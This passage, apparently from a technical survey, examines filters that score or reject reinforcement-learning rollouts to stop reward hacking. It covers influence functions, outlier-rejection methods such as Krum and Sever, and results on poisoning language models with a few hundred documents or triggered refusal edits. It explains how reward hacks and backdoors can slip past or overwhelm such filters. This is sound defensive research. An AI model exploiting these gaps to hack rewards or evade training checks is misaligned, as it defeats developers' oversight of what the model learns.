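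The clean run takes the place of a trusted reference here, and it has similar weaknesses. Developers need worked examples of the task without the loophole, and those examples have to use the abilities that reinforcement learning should improve. A hack can still pass the filter if it changes the model along one of the trusted directions. The filter also blocks even a legitimate new skill if learning it requires other directions, and a model limited to one direction can learn little that the examples did not contain. Deng and colleagues report promising early results from updating the trusted directions during training. But if the new directions came from rollouts that earned a high proxy reward, a hack's direction could become trusted too.

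## Checking whether predicted effects match real ones

A filter relies on predictions of how each sample will affect the model. Removing a single sample and repeating the training rarely works as a test of such a prediction. In reinforcement learning, removing one sample usually changes the final policy so little that chance differences between runs hide the effect, as Liu, Tang and colleagues explain in *RL-IF*. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that retraining could give noisy results even for an image classifier. Researchers therefore usually remove many samples at once and compare the predicted effect of the whole group with the measured one.

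### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw $m$ random groups of training samples, all the same size.
2. Retrain the model without each group and record the actual change in the reference loss.
3. Add up the influence scores of the samples in each group to get the predicted change.
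4. Rank the groups by predicted change and by actual change, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If no two groups tie and $d_j$ is the difference between group $j$'s two ranks, the score is

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For example, suppose that removing samples A to E should change the reference loss by 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3 units. Positive numbers belong to useful samples, because the loss rises without them. Retraining without five pairs gives these results:

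| Removed pair | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A, E | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C, D | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D, E | −4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A real test needs more groups. Park and colleagues recommend retraining 100 to 500 models and averaging the result over many test examples.

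A high LDS supports discarding the worst-scoring samples, but it doesn't show that zero is the right cutoff. Subtracting 3 from every score in the example would lower every pair's prediction by 6, which leaves the ranking and the LDS unchanged. But a filter that rejects negative scores would then reject four of the five samples instead of two.

### Following a sample through later rounds

The PPO influence scores in the previous section cover only one round of training. RL-IF estimates what would happen if developers left a sample out of one update and then continued training for several rounds, collecting new rollouts with the changed policy.

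Leaving sample $z$ out of a batch of $b$ shifts the parameters by $\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. RL-IF follows this shift through each later step:

$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = (I-\eta H)\,\Delta + B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

The first term is the optimisation effect. Later gradients are computed at slightly different parameters, and the Hessian $H$ of the later batch describes how much those gradients change. The second term is the sampling effect. $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the shift in the policy that collected the current round's rollouts, and the matrix $B$ describes how that shift changes the average gradient by making some actions more likely. RL-IF can estimate this effect on average because an action's probability varies smoothly with the parameters, even though the sampled action doesn't. The sampling term is zero until the next round begins, because the current rollouts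 already exist. The influence score is the dot product of $\Delta$ with the gradient of the chosen measure. One backward pass through the recorded training steps scores every sample.

One extra step can reverse the sign of a score. In the earlier two-parameter example, the sample with gradient $(3,2)$ lowered the reference loss by 0.4. Suppose $H$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The next step then multiplies the first component of the sample's effect by 0 and the second by 0.9. The helpful part disappears and most of the harmful part remains, so the reference loss ends up 0.18 higher than it would have been without the sample.

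Liu and colleagues found similar reversals in LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Some samples that steadied the craft looked harmful over one round but improved the agent's behaviour over several. Other samples looked useful at first and proved harmful later. The one-round scores also tended to overrate actions from late in an episode. A filter using only these scores would have discarded some of the steadying moves, and it might also discard the first steps of any skill that takes several rounds to become useful.

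To test their scores, Liu and colleagues trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two rounds with PPO. They drew 100 random groups of 4,096 samples, retrained 32 times without each group, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method correctly identifies which of two random groups has the more harmful effect. This figure is a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped distributions.

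| Method | LDS on Ant | LDS on HalfCheetah | Correct choice between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 52% and 55% |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 56% and 57% |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 | 56% and 57% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even RL-IF is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular sample. Testing groups doesn't by itself make the scores look worse. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) shows that if the samples' real effects add up, the ordinary correlation across random groups equals the correlation across single samples. However, some of the shortfall is probably noise that remained after 32 retrainings, in which case the scores are better than they look.

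Liu and colleagues could test single samples directly in FrozenLake, a small grid world, using 256 retraining runs. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.69 for full RL-IF, 0.54 for TracIn and 0.46 for RL-IF without the sampling effect, although the last two estimates were imprecise. The sampling effect apparently mattered here, though it made no difference for the robots. Language models might resemble either case.

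### RINSE, a filter that looks several rounds ahead

Liu and colleagues turned these scores into a filter called RINSE. It first trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the average reward falls. It then scores all the samples from those rounds by their effect on the last policy's expected reward, leaving out the sampling effect to save computation. It drops some of the samples with harmful scores, usually the worst 10% of them, then returns to the starting parameters and trains again on the rest. The model therefore learns from the harmful samples at first, but RINSE discards that version.

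Across six simulated tasks, RINSE needed on average 43% fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. IIF, the one-round filter from the previous section, needed about 32% fewer. RINSE made each round take 62% to 128% longer, and in two of the six tasks the extra time outweighed the savings. In a test with the language model GPT-Neo, RINSE reached the lowest toxicity that ordinary training achieved more than three times as fast.

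The benefit of looking further ahead levelled off at about five rounds, and very long horizons sometimes made the selection slightly worse. On HalfCheetah, discarding at least half of the samples with harmful scores gave worse results than not filtering.

Like IIF, RINSE uses the proxy reward as its reference, so it does not defend against reward hacking. Its longer forecast might even lead it to favour a hack that keeps raising the proxy reward for several rounds.

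### Do the scores find the samples that taught a behaviour?

A filter against hacking needs to find the samples responsible for one particular behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this for language models by controlling what the models could learn from:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and found the training sentences that contained it.
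2. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. They kept the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, since the first model had probably learned the answers from the removed sentences.
4. They checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

The experiments used GPT-2-style models and up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence, such as "There are few cars", with an incorrect one, such as "There are all cars". A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

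On average, the scores favoured sentences with the property, but their accuracy varied widely. With the largest grammar model and the best scoring method, 86% of the top ten sentences had the property when that property was the use of "there" with words such as "few". The share was at most 51% for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% in one collection of text and 26% in another. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so a complicated score is not always better than a simple search for an obvious marker.

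Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. These sentences may really have helped the model, though Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without them to find out. But a filter that dropped everything with a high score would also remove a lot of ordinary text.

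The plain gradient comparison, which is closest to what most rollout filters use, was consistently the weakest of the three scoring methods. For reflexives and negative-type words, subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential. This supports subtracting the gradient for honest solutions from the gradient for hacks, although developers would need examples of both on similar problems. All of these results come from small models, each trained with a single random seed.

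### Where the errors come from

Influence functions assume a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks lack. Basu and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Effects were also harder to predict in deeper networks.

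Part of the mismatch arises because the scores describe a model that stays close to its current state, while retraining from scratch can produce a very different one. Grosse and colleagues make this point, drawing on *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). A filter that runs during training also deals with the current model, so tests based on full retraining may be somewhat too strict for it.

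The optimiser is another source of error, because most formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with the adaptive optimiser AdamW. Its rescaling of each parameter's update can change the sign of a score, just as the inverse Hessian can. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the actual effect of removing a sample from one update, keeping the rest of the training data and its order fixed. These are some of the rank correlations:

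| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

RL-IF's formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while Liu and colleagues trained Ant and HalfCheetah with a similar adaptive optimiser, Adam. Correcting this mismatch might raise their scores, but Deng, Hu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

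The remaining errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of steps the forecast covers. For very short forecasts, the AdamW formula ranked the samples in a batch almost perfectly. However, short forecasts can miss later effects, as in LunarLander. In one image-classification experiment that used the scores to select training data, the best forecast length was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

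Finally, the effect of removing a group of rollouts can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. If 20 rollouts contain the same hack, leaving out any one may change almost nothing, even though leaving out all 20 could prevent the hack. Adding up the separate effects would therefore make the group look harmless. Basu and colleagues cite 2019 work by Koh and others in which influence functions predicted group effects well, but those models had a bowl-shaped loss. In neural networks, even the most accurate scores become less reliable as the group grows.

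### Exact influence scores and their cost

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids most of these approximations by treating the whole training run as one calculation and computing exactly how its result changes when a sample's weight changes slightly. The algorithm works backwards from the finished model through every update, including the optimiser's running averages. Storing the model after every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a few checkpoints and recomputes the steps between them.

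Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the test by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and all other sources of randomness. The scores then predict how this particular model would have turned out, without chance differences between runs obscuring the result. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by more than a factor of ten.

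So for small changes to ordinary training data, MAGIC's predicted effects nearly match the real ones. Accuracy drops as more data is removed, because even an exact score describes only the effect of small changes to the original dataset. In tests by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the LDS of the exact scores fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and explaining 500 separate predictions requires 500 backward passes. Chen and colleagues tried to approximate all 500 with 100 passes, which reduced the LDS on CIFAR-10 from 0.91 to 0.45. But a filter usually needs only a sample's effect on the average reference loss, which requires just one pass.

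The larger obstacle to using MAGIC as a filter is that it needs a completed training run. Developers could apply it to a short stretch of training, then redo that stretch without the harmful samples, as RINSE does. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which can mean changing the training method. Randomly sampling new rollouts breaks this condition. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to whole trajectories, but for imitation learning, where the model copies recorded behaviour.

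### Why weak scores can still improve training

RINSE made training much more efficient with scores whose correlation with real effects was only about 0.2. To see how this is possible, suppose a filter drops the worst-scoring 10% of 4,096 samples, and that predicted and actual effects both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.2. About 36% of the dropped samples would be useful. But the dropped samples would on average be 0.35 standard deviations more harmful than a typical sample, and with 410 of them, chance would change this average by only about 0.05. The filter would therefore misjudge many individual samples but still reliably remove a batch that is more harmful than average, with a fifth of the benefit of a perfect ranking.

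The most extreme scores may also be more reliable than the rest. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a mathematical analysis of one widely used method, finds that treating the model as linear causes substantial errors but still separates highly influential samples from those with little influence. This could help explain why filters often work best when they remove only a small share of the data.

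Under either explanation, dropping the worst-scoring samples offers little protection against a rare hack. Under the same assumptions, a hack that is three standard deviations more harmful than a typical sample has a 24% chance of being among the dropped 10%. With a correlation of 0.7, the chance would be 87%. Scoring errors also don't average out across rollouts that use the same hack, because those rollouts get similar scores.

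A scoring method can fail this way and still have a good LDS. Suppose 10 of the 4,096 samples are hacks, each three standard deviations more harmful than average. Suppose also that the method scores every other sample exactly right but gives the hacks the opposite sign. Its scores would still have a correlation of about 0.96 with the real effects, even though it would recommend training on every hack. Developers who want to stop hacking therefore need a more targeted test. They could plant a known loophole, train with and without the rollouts that exploit it, and check whether the scores pick out those rollouts, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with grammar.

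## Rejecting outliers when there is no trusted reference

Without trusted data, a filter can still compare the samples in a batch with one another and reject the ones that stand out. These methods come from robust statistics. Many have mathematical guarantees, but nearly all the guarantees assume that most of the data is good.

### Contamination and the breakdown point

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of bad data, called contamination. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, write it as

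$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi + \varepsilon H$$

A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the samples comes from the good distribution $\Phi$, which is a normal distribution in Huber's version. The rest come from $H$, which can be any distribution. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a harsher version in which an adversary inspects $n$ good samples and then replaces any $\varepsilon n$ of them, so it can remove the most useful samples as well as add harmful ones.

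The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad samples that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of $N$ good samples it is $1/(N+1)$, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains, because a single bad sample is enough if it is extreme. For the median it is 1/2. That is the highest possible value for any estimate that shifts when all the data shifts. (A rule that always answers zero never breaks down, but it is useless.)

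*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains this limit. If half of the data is fake and differs from the real half only in its centre, the data alone can't show which half is real.

The trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging, is a compromise between the mean and the median. Suppose ten samples each give a gradient for a single parameter, and that good samples give +1 and bad ones −9:

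| Bad samples | Mean | Median | 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 of 10 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 of 10 | −2 | +1 | −0.67 |
| 6 of 10 | −5 | −9 | −5.67 |

With two bad samples, the mean has the wrong sign, while the trimmed mean and the median are exactly right. With three, the trimmed mean is also wrong, because it removes only two samples from each end. When most of the samples are bad, the median is further from the true value than the mean is.

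### Combining gradients from unreliable workers

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the median and the trimmed mean to gradients, one parameter at a time. Each of $m$ workers computes a gradient from its own $n$ samples. Some workers are Byzantine, meaning they can send anything. Because the server sorts the values separately for each parameter, the trimmed mean can include a worker's gradient for one parameter and exclude it for another.

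Both methods require the bad share $\alpha$ to be below one half, and the median needs an additional margin for sampling error. The trimmed mean must also discard at least a share $\alpha$ at each end, so the server needs to know an upper limit on $\alpha$. For a bowl-shaped loss, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the trimmed mean's final error is then at most about

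$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The median adds a term of $1/n$. The first term in the formula is the damage from bad workers, and the second is ordinary sampling error. Yin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid either. The damage falls as $n$ grows because averaging over more samples makes the honest gradients more alike, so a bad gradient has to be closer to them to pass as honest. A filter that compares single rollouts has $n=1$ and doesn't get this benefit.

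In a test with 40 workers learning to recognise handwritten digits, two workers had systematically wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

Krum, from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, compares whole gradients instead of separate entries. If at most $f$ of $n$ gradients are bad, Krum scores gradient $V_i$ by

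$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j\rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ gradients closest to it. The server uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores the others.

Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, where $f$ of the $n$ gradients are bad, so slightly less than half can be bad. The honest gradients also can't be too noisy. With ten gradients, two of them bad, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical error of an honest gradient to be less than one sixth of the true gradient's length. When both conditions hold, Krum's choice points in roughly the right direction on average. The gradient of a single rollout is probably much too noisy, as GradAlign's unreliable scores suggest. Averaging each gradient over 100 samples would cut the noise tenfold.

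*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly different version of Krum that holds whenever less than half of the gradients are bad. This version's squared error is at most 8 times the honest gradients' variance when 20% of the gradients are bad, 18 times at 40%, and 153 times at 49%, so the guarantee becomes very weak before the bad share reaches one half.

In practice, Krum can fail with far fewer bad workers. It failed against Fang and colleagues' attack on federated learning when only a fifth of the devices were compromised, probably because the honest devices' updates varied too much.

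### Finding outliers among many parameters

Errors too small to notice in any one parameter can add up to a large error across all of them. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the honest gradients vary independently around their average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. A typical honest gradient is about 100 units from the honest average, since $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. Suppose also that 10% of the gradients are bad and identical, with every entry 1 unit above the honest average. No single entry looks unusual, and the bad gradients are also 100 units from the honest average, no further than a typical honest gradient.

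But they all err in the same direction, so they shift the plain mean by 0.1 in every entry, or 10 units in total. They shift the median even more, by 0.14 per entry and 14 in total. If the true gradient is 5 units long, either error is larger than the gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, without extra assumptions about the data, the error of the entry-by-entry median and trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of parameters.

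Removing distant samples doesn't solve this either. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that several methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have a breakdown point of at most $1/(d+1)$ in $d$ dimensions. This limit is one third with two parameters and practically zero with four billion.

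In the example, however, the bad gradients are easy to see along the line between the two groups. Along this line, the honest gradients vary by about 1 unit and the bad ones are 100 units away. The variance is therefore about 900, compared with about 1 in other directions, so singular value decomposition finds this direction immediately.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to remove backdoors. A backdoor makes a model behave normally except when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular coloured pixel, which causes the answer the attacker wants. The method has four steps:

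1. Train a classifier on all the data, including any planted images.
2. For each class, take the network's internal representation of every image and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, and score each image by its squared position along that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of planted images the developers expect.

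If the planted share $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the method reliably separates the two groups when their centres are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation within either group in any direction. The required distance grows as planted images become rarer, from $7.7\sigma$ when 10% of the images are planted to $24.5\sigma$ when 1% are.

In the main tests, attackers planted 250 or 500 images in a class of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Before filtering, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained without planted images. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, so the good data does not have to be uniform. It failed on raw pixels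 because the trigger stood out only in the trained network's representation.

With a limit of 250 planted images, the algorithm removes 375 images from every class, so it rejects many good images even when it finds all the planted ones. Average accuracy can hide this loss if the rejected images are rare.

Sever, a method from Diakonikolas and colleagues, applies the same kind of score to gradients. It trains a model, subtracts the average gradient from each sample's gradient, and finds the top singular direction of the results. It then removes samples whose gradients lie far along that direction, and repeats the process until it finds no more to remove. The reasoning is that bad samples can do serious damage only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which creates a direction of unusually high variance.

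If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, Sever has at least a 90% chance of stopping where the true gradient's length is at most on the order of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. For a bowl-shaped loss, this means the loss is close to its minimum. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters, but it is informative only when the bad share $\varepsilon$ is small. The experiments used a bad share of at most 10%.

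On a spam dataset with 1% bad emails, Sever's error rate was at most 7.3% under every attack tested. The other filters' worst error rates ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%, and the error rate without any bad data was 3%. With 3% bad emails, Sever's error rate reached 13.5% because some bad emails had no effect on the gradient until Sever removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error rate to at most 7.4%. In a separate test on predicting drug activity, most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly good data, which gave the remaining outliers more influence.

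Sever normally filters after training converges, which would be too late in reinforcement learning because the policy would already have produced new rollouts from what it learned. Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe a version that filters gradients at every step, but filtering takes more computation than an ordinary step.

### Certified defences

Testing a filter against known attacks does not show how it will handle a new one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates an upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given share of samples. The paper's filter discards samples that are too far from the centre of their class, and the calculation finds the most harmful data that could still pass. The limit is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are similar and that the filter removes little of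 importance from the good data.

They compared a filter that knew the true class centres with one that calculated them from the poisoned data. The table gives the highest error rates when an attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data:

| Class centres | Handwritten 1s and 7s | Dogs and fish |
|---|---|---|
| True centres | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| Calculated from the poisoned data | 40% | 22% |

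Without poisoned data, the error rate was about 1% on both datasets. The two filters used the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from the reference. Even with the true centres, adding 3% poisoned data to a set of film reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, because the reviews contained so many irrelevant words that harmful samples could look ordinary.

Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates require a bowl-shaped loss, so they don't cover neural networks. *UTrace* (2024) reports that most certified methods train a large ensemble of models, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents exact certificates for standard training, but computing them usually becomes impractical as models grow.

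Filters without certificates have often failed against attackers who know about them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks that got past a wide range of common filters, including ones based on loss and on singular value decomposition. The same filters had stopped older attacks that were not designed to evade them, so a filter's success against such attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

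### Poisoning language models with a few documents

Recent attacks on language models use far smaller shares of bad data than these experiments did. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed roughly constant, even though the largest models learned from far more clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

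*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the finding that 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor, while 100 generally were not. In the largest run, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The backdoor only made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model more complicated behaviour.

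Attacks on later stages of training can also be small. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Changing 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Without the trigger, it almost always refused. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two studies in which backdoors from pretraining survived both fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences.

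The guarantees above are of little use against such attacks. At a share of 0.00016%, the separation condition for spectral signatures requires the poisoned documents to be almost $2{,}000\sigma$ from the clean ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work, though without a guarantee.

Sever's bound would be tiny at that share, but it concerns the average loss. A backdoor hardly changes the average because it affects only inputs with the trigger. The same could be true of a hack that works on only a few tasks, so a filter could keep the average gradient accurate and still let the model learn the hack.

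### Why reward hacking breaks the assumptions

Standard robust methods look for the minority component in the data and reduce its influence, as *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) describes. This works when bad samples stay rare. Reward hacks may be rare at first, but each update that reinforces a hack makes it more common in the next batch.

Early in training, the outlier may be a genuine solution. If only one of 16 rollouts in a GRPO group succeeds, it gets by far the largest advantage. If the rollouts' gradients have equal length before GRPO multiplies them by the advantages, that success accounts for 15/16 of the group's total squared gradient length. The top singular direction will then almost coincide with that rollout's gradient, and Sever would remove the rollout first, whether it was the model's first hack or its first honest solution. The filter would therefore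 prevent both from spreading.

As a hack spreads, its copies make one another look less like outliers. Krum is especially vulnerable to this because it favours gradients with close neighbours. Suppose a batch has seven honest rollouts and three copies of a hack, and Krum allows for three bad gradients, so each score is the sum of five distances. The true gradient is 0.5 units long, and the hack's gradient has the same length and the opposite direction. Each honest gradient is the true gradient plus a random error 1 unit long. Assume each error is at right angles to the true gradient and to the other errors, which is nearly true of random errors in high dimensions.

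The squared distance is then 2 between two honest gradients, 2 between a hack and an honest gradient, and zero between two hacks. Each honest rollout scores $5\times2=10$ and each hack scores $2\times0+3\times2=6$, so Krum chooses a hack even though hacks make up only 30% of the batch. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the honest gradients are much noisier than it allows.

Spectral filters can tolerate more copies, but they fail when the hack reaches a majority. Suppose that the honest and hacking gradients form two tight groups 1 unit apart, and that a share $q$ of the batch is hacks. The batch average is then $q$ units from the honest group and $1-q$ from the hacks. Squaring these distances gives the outlier scores:

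| Share of hacks | Score of each hack | Score of each honest rollout | The filter first removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | Hacks |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | Hacks |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | Honest rollouts |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | Honest rollouts |

Once hacks make up more than half of the rollouts, the filter speeds up their spread by removing the remaining honest ones. Hacks can reach a majority quickly. In the maths experiments with GRIFT, 92% of responses were hacks by training step 20. The filter can also fail on individual tasks much earlier, because a hack that is rare across a batch may already account for most rollouts on the one problem it exploits.

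Even when fewer than half of the rollouts are bad, high variance along a direction does not show which side is bad. If 10% of the rollouts use a new and better way to solve a problem, their gradients may be as similar to one another as those of a hack, and the filter would give them the same high scores. GRIFT also finds groups of similar gradients, but it relies on an expert to identify the honest group.

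Some kinds of bad data are easier to handle, even when they make up most of the data. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (2020) describes when a method can recover the right answer even though most measurements are wrong. The errors must not depend on the rest of the data, and they must be as likely to be too high as too low. Coin-flip rewards come fairly close to meeting these conditions, which may be one reason the filters in earlier sections worked on them. Reward errors from a hack meet neither condition, because they depend on what the model did and always make the reward too high.

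### Learning when most of the data is bad

Charikar and colleagues show that learning can still be possible when the good share $\alpha$ is below one half, if the algorithm may return more than one answer. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list in which at least one entry is guaranteed to be approximately right. In the earlier example with six gradients at −9 and four at +1, the list would contain both −9 and +1.

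The list can be short because bad samples that resemble the good data can shift the answer only a little, and those that would shift it further form a separate group, which the algorithm can give its own entry. A batch can hold only about $1/\alpha$ groups as large as the good one, so the length of the list depends on $1/\alpha$. With 92% hacks, as in the GRIFT example, $\alpha$ is 0.08, which leaves room for about 12 such groups.

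Choosing from the list requires outside information. In the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues, this comes from a few samples that the developers know are good. Selecting one of $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ trusted samples, so going from 10 candidates to 100 only about doubles the number needed. In the example, one verified gradient near +1 would be enough. Training a model on trusted data alone would require much more of it. Zeno and FLTrust, the federated learning methods described earlier, use a few reference samples in a similar way.

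The answers are less precise than when most of the data is good. When a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is good, the error in estimating an average is about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, ignoring constants and logarithms, or $3.2\sigma$ when 10% is good. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods that used trusted samples to choose from a list could be no more accurate than the best candidate on it. The main results of Charikar and colleagues also assume convex (bowl-shaped) losses.

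For reward hacking, the trusted samples could be a few rollouts that people have checked. These would have to fit the current tasks and be free of the hack. The batch must also still contain a reasonable share of honest solutions. If the model has stopped producing them, the list may not contain a good answer to pick out using the trusted rollouts.

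## Dropping, down-weighting or penalising a flagged rollout

Whether developers drop, down-weight or penalise a flagged rollout affects how strongly GRPO reinforces the others on the same problem, as the earlier four-rollout example showed. An example with a larger group also shows what happens when the filter misses some hacks.

### What each choice does to a group of 16

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. Four are hacks and two are honest solutions, all with a reward of 1. The other ten fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success has an advantage of $(1-0.375)/0.484 = 1.29$, whether it is honest or not. If the filter catches all four hacks, the options have these effects:

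| What the filter does with the hacks | Each hack | Each honest solution | Each failure | Total for the four hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +5.16 |
| Halves their weight | +0.65 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +2.58 |
| Drops them after computing the advantages | none | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Drops them before computing the advantages | none | +2.24 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Sets their reward to 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −1.51 |
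| Sets their reward to −1 | −1.46 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −5.84 |

Halving the weight of the hacks only slows their spread. Dropping the four hacks before computing advantages leaves the two honest solutions as the only successes among 12 rollouts, instead of two of six successes among 16, which raises their advantage. Only lowering the reward trains the model against the hacks themselves. A reward of −1 does this much more strongly than a reward of 0, but it also brings the group's average below zero, so training slightly reinforces ordinary failures, which score 0.

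Real filters miss some hacks. If this one catches only three of the four and drops them early, the missed hack gets an advantage of +1.83, more than it would get without a filter. If the filter instead sets the three rewards to 0, the missed hack gets +2.08 and the caught ones get −0.48 each. The four advantages sum to +0.64, so training still reinforces hacking overall, though less than with dropping.

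Penalising works only if the average hack earns less than the average non-hack, because advantages in a group add up to zero and the total for the hacks must be negative. Let $m$ be the share of hacks that the filter misses, and $p$ the success rate of the other rollouts. If a caught hack earns 0, the average hack earns $m$ and the average non-hack earns $p$, so the condition is $m < p$. In this group $p$ is 2/12, so the filter must catch more than 83% of the hacks. If a caught hack earns −1, the condition becomes $2m-1<p$, and catching 42% is enough. Dropping has no such threshold, because every missed hack gets a positive advantage unless all the remaining rollouts succeed.

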